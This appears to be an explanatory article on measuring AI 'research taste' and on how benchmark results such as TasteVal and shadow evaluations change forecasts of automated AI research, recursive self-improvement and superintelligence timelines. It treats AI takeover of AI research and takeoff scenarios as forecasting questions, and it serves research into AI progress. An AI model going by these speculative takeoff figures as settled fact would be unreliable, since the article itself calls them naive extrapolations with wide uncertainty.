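| Grades from experts | Whether the evidence would convince someone who knows the question well | Good work that differs from the expert's own approach |
| Process records | When the agent changed course, misread a result or stopped | Choices made without written reasons, and whether the question was worth asking |

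In the shadow evaluations, the grades showed that the TabPFN argument was unconvincing, and the log showed that the agent had committed to it with most of its time left. Neither could show whether a different choice at that point would have worked. Somebody would have to go back to the same point and try the alternatives to find out.

With the released logs, such a test could be run without six days of work from every participant. A tester could stop the personality project at the point where the agent's first review gave it 3 out of 10. Experienced researchers, able beginners and newer models would read the same results and choose whether to continue, redesign the experiments or start again. Agents could then carry out each choice several times with the same remaining budget, and the original authors could grade the papers without knowing which choice had led to each one. If the experienced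 researchers' choices led to better papers than the beginners' choices, the test would show that experience improves skill at deciding when to abandon failing work. The models' choices could then be compared with those of both groups.

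## What do the results imply for forecasts of autonomous research?

If AI agents could write flawless experiment code in seconds, the researcher in the nine-language task would still have only 40 hours on one processor, enough for about twenty experiments. Her result would depend almost entirely on which twenty she ran. An AI company has many more processors, but the computing time they provide would still limit its experiments. Once writing code no longer slows the company down, choosing better experiments helps about as much as having faster processors. Forecasters therefore need to quantify research taste to predict how much AI will speed up AI research, and until 2026 they had to guess.

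### Estimating taste by judgement

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, which underlies the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided research into implementing experiments and selecting them. They estimated that AI systems that made coding about 100 times as fast would make research only about five times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide which to run.

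To find out how much faster research could go with better experiment selection, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary companies, one where everyone was as good as the company's best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The typical answer was that the first company would progress 6.25 times as fast, with a factor of 3.25 coming from experiment selection.

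Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimated how much research would speed up if a company could run many fast copies of AI systems as good as the best human researchers. Multiplying separate speedups together gave a factor of 417. Two methods that relied more on surveys gave 26 and 24. They felt 417 was too high and chose 25. They later added a note that the forecast depends heavily on intuitive judgement.

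Their next forecast, the AI Futures Model, gives taste a larger role. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the model first predicts when AI will automate coding, then when its research taste will match the best human's, and finally how fast AI will improve after that. The fastest outcomes usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which AI has already automated research and better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

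A small difference in either rate can determine whether growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, the first three take about 44 months and the process keeps slowing. If each takes 20% less time than the one before, the first three take about 29 months. In theory, an unlimited number would then fit into 60 months, though real systems would reach some limit first.

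Under Lifland's December 2025 estimates, each doubling took 20% longer than the last in the median case, but doublings sped up in 38% of simulations. Because no test of taste was available, the forecasters estimated its rate of improvement from how quickly AI systems had passed through the range of human ability on other measures.

A forecast can avoid the problem by not modeling taste separately. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats taste and software engineering as one skill. That may be enough to predict when AI will automate research, but according to the note, the model does not cover how fast progress would be afterwards. In the AI Futures Model, taste matters most in that later period.

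### Replacing the guess with a measurement

The forecasters saw early TasteVal results before Jaffe and Sherburn published them. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. His colleague Brendan chose 2.69, partly because of the same results, and Kokotajlo kept his estimate at 3. The results brought their estimates somewhat closer together, but the forecasters still relied on their own judgement.

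Jaffe and Sherburn went further and put their own measurement into the model. They expressed growth in taste relative to gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability that TasteVal scores closely track. Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026 imply that taste doubles about every 8 index points. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. The AI Futures Project puts current progress at 15 points a year, so taste would grow about 3.7-fold in a year at Kokotajlo's rate and 9.6-fold at TasteVal's.

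| Result of 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's estimate (about 8 points per doubling) | TasteVal's rate (4.6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The median moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts, because they hold only if the recent trend continues, taste improves as fast in large-scale research as on TasteVal's one-processor tasks, and the parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out improve as fast as those it measures.

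The measurement is also less precise than the table suggests. TasteVal's best estimate implies faster progress than Kokotajlo guessed, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. This includes his guess of 8, so the data do not show that it was too slow. The trend has also changed before. Until December 2025, the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points. Forecasters who relied on that trend would have missed the acceleration, and they could miss a slowdown if they rely on the new one.

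### Would progress sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses a related question. If a company stopped adding researchers and processors, would better AI models still make progress accelerate? Better models can help to find better algorithms, which then produce better models. Progress accelerates on its own only if this loop is strong enough:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points from better algorithms > 1

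The economists set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They set the third at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.154, so a model that scores one point higher has to add roughly 15% to research effort.

The economists estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Engineers at Anthropic reported that a recent model made them four times as productive, while studies from the time of the older model had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 0.09 per point. That is below the threshold, and the economists think the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

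The threshold is uncertain. One estimate cited in the paper puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other figures unchanged, that would more than double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 0.07, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

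The economists left research taste for later work, and Jaffe and Sherburn used their results to fill it in. If experiments become twice as productive every 4.6 points, each point adds ln 2 ÷ 4.6, or 0.151, to the effective amount of computing for experiments. The total gain in research effort per point is then:

γ × share of spending on AI researchers + 0.151 × share of spending on experiments

Here γ measures how much a better model adds to the work of each AI researcher. The economists put it between 0.15 and 0.3. The table shows the formula's result for two laboratories, and the loop sustains itself where that result is above 0.154.

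| How the laboratory spends its research money | Gain per point if γ = 0.22 | Gain per point if γ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Half on experiments, half on AI researchers, nothing on people | 0.185 | 0.225 |
| A third each on experiments, AI researchers and people | 0.124 | 0.150 |

The fully automated laboratory easily passes the threshold, while the second laboratory falls short even with the highest value of γ. The second laboratory is more realistic for now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. The calculation therefore describes what could happen after AI has taken over research, but does not predict when that will be.

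It also assumes that γ doesn't already include taste. A better model may be a more productive researcher partly because it picks better experiments, in which case the formula counts the same improvement twice.

### Sixteenfold or less than twofold

TasteVal's compute multiplier, which measures speed, doubles every 3.0 months, while its performance multiplier, which measures the final result, doubles every 14.6 months. At these rates, the compute multiplier grows 16-fold in a year and the performance multiplier about 1.8-fold. Given the confidence intervals, a year's growth could be anywhere from about 5-fold to 130-fold for the compute multiplier and from 1.3-fold to 2.7-fold for the performance multiplier.

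Suppose a laboratory's agents need a year to solve a problem, and then become 16 times as efficient. They would now solve it in a little over three weeks. If the laboratory has enough equally valuable problems, it can solve 16 of them in a year, and the 16-fold figure is a good guide. If it keeps working on the first problem, the remaining 49 weeks may improve the result only slightly, and the 1.8-fold figure is a good guide instead.

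Both forecasting models predict how much faster research will go, so they need a measure of speed. They also have a separate term for ideas becoming harder to find. The performance multiplier already reflects the slowdown in progress on a task, so using it in these models would count part of that slowdown twice. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore chose the more suitable of their two measures, the one for speed. The performance multiplier is better suited to predicting how good a result agents will get from a fixed budget.

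The choice can reverse a conclusion. At 15 index points a year, the performance multiplier doubles about every 18 points and adds 0.038 per point instead of 0.151. For the fully automated laboratory with a γ of 0.22, the gain per point would fall from 0.185 to 0.129, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself.

The compute multiplier also can't grow 16-fold a year for long if models are compared directly with people. In the nine-language task, the highest possible multiplier is 40 ÷ 2, or 20, which a model would get by matching the expert's final error with its first two-hour experiment. Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3 across TasteVal's tasks. If that doubled every three months, its successors would reach 20 in a little over nine months. Jaffe and Sherburn can measure higher multipliers by comparing new models with stronger earlier models instead of with people, but those comparisons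 depend on beating the expert's final score, and final scores have improved slowly.

TasteVal measures time saved on one processor, while companies run thousands at once, which further complicates forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a company with a tenth of its computing power would still progress at 40% of its former speed. If the same relationship holds in the other direction, doubling the number of processors would make research only about 1.3 times as fast. Reaching every result in half the time would make research twice as fast, so a doubling on TasteVal could speed up research more than doubling the hardware. But limits on parallel work could also slow an automated laboratory. According to a July 2026 report described in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, these limits could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

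### If choosing problems improves more slowly

Little evidence supports the assumption that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments, because TasteVal tests only the second. This table shows how much depends on that assumption if overall taste is the geometric mean of the two skills. Overall taste then doubles if both skills double, or if one quadruples while the other stays the same. In each row, experimental taste doubles every 4.6 points.

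| Choosing problems doubles every | Overall taste doubles every |
|---|---|
| 4.6 points (Jaffe and Sherburn's assumption) | 4.6 points |
| 15.7 points (TasteVal's rate before December 2025) | 7.1 points |
| Never | 9.2 points |

In the second row, most of the difference from Kokotajlo's 8 points disappears. In the third row, taste improves more slowly than he guessed, and putting that number into the AI Futures Model should move its forecast date for superintelligence later than 2030.5. The equal weights are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much each skill contributes to research progress.

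Progress could slow even more if one skill can't make up for the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an example in which training a model requires two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Suppose each process uses 50 units of computing. If AI makes the first 16 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to about 53, so training becomes 1.9 times as efficient. Even if the first process needed no computing at all, training would be only twice as efficient. The paper calls this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, limited by whatever AI cannot improve.

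Problem choice could plausibly hold research back less than this. A laboratory that finishes projects in three weeks can start several, see which look promising and drop the rest. It therefore needs less foresight about problems, much as OpenAI's model needed little sense of which mathematics problems it could solve when it could attempt 4,000. The economists also point out that a system built to optimise narrow measures might discover something broadly useful, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. The laboratory would still need judgement when a small trial gives little evidence of a problem's value, for instance when a method's benefit appears only in a very large model.

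### Evidence from inside the companies

Companies can observe real research instead of test tasks. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. They add that this contribution does not appear in OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

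An agent can save people weeks of work without being able to run a project alone, because a project contains many tasks. If an agent has an independent 50% chance of completing each of five consecutive tasks without help, it will complete all five about 3% of the time. At 90% per task, the chance would be 59%. A steady rise in success on single tasks could therefore lead to a rather sudden rise in the number of projects that agents finish alone. That increase would not show whether agents could decide which projects to start.

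Anthropic has published more direct evidence about judgement. Favaro and Clark's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), as summarised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the people half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. That is a clear improvement, although a win rate does not measure how much better the winning decisions were. Favaro and Clark also report that the code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but this does not necessarily mean that the company learned eight times as much.

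Estimates of the overall benefit differ widely. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, but a 2026 METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Kokotajlo estimates a twofold gain for coding at the leading companies. If the true figure is 2, the gain over the 16 index points is about 0.04 per point instead of 0.09, which is much further below the threshold for self-sustaining progress.

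How companies use their processors suggests that choosing better experiments would be valuable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI devoted about 90% of its research computing in 2024 to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Learning more from each experiment would make most of that computing more productive, although a shortage of processors could still limit how much an automated laboratory achieves.

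### Two readings of the same evidence

Kirgis and colleagues, including Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, carried out the shadow evaluations. They point out in their paper that many forecasts of explosive progress assume AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, while there is little evidence that agents can answer open-ended research questions. Most of the recent work on the subject tests whether agents can improve a fixed score. They argue that an agent cannot choose good hypotheses, or recognise that it should start over, just by raising a score step by step.

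On this view, TasteVal's rapid trend is weak evidence about the rest of research, because a computer can score all of its tasks. The shadow evaluations tested an assumption in many forecasts, that researchers will hand whole projects to agents and get back results that advance their work. In both cases, the original authors rejected the agents' results. Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and their coauthors call this early evidence and see shadow evaluations as a complement to automatically scored tests.

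The case for faster timelines starts with how quickly AI's limitations have disappeared. The AI Futures Project judges that events have moved at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. At 75%, AI would fully automate coding by the middle of 2027. Predictions of that date based on coding speedups, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete gave similar answers, though the forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed their views. Still, TasteVal is separate evidence that models can already match good researchers at part of the job that many people expected to be harder than coding. Companies may not yet have trained models directly for this work, so doing so could bring further gains.

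The two readings differ partly because they address different questions. The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without slowdowns such as those imposed by governments. Actual progress could be slower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The shadow evaluations show what two models could do in mid-2026, and later agents might succeed where those failed. The two readings differ more directly over whether skill at checkable research will carry over to open-ended research.

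Evidence on that question may not bring forecasters together quickly. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) estimated the chance that AI progress, measured by growth in effective computing power, would accelerate threefold by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then gave estimates for a scenario in which evaluations showed AI systems doing better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%.

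A more informative test would give each new model both the TasteVal tasks and a fresh set of unpublished research questions, with the original authors grading the papers. If the compute multiplier rose 16-fold in a year while the authors kept rejecting the papers for the same reasons, forecasters should stop using TasteVal's rate for research taste as a whole. If the papers improved along with the multiplier, that would be the first real support for assuming that the unmeasured parts of taste improve as fast as the measured parts.
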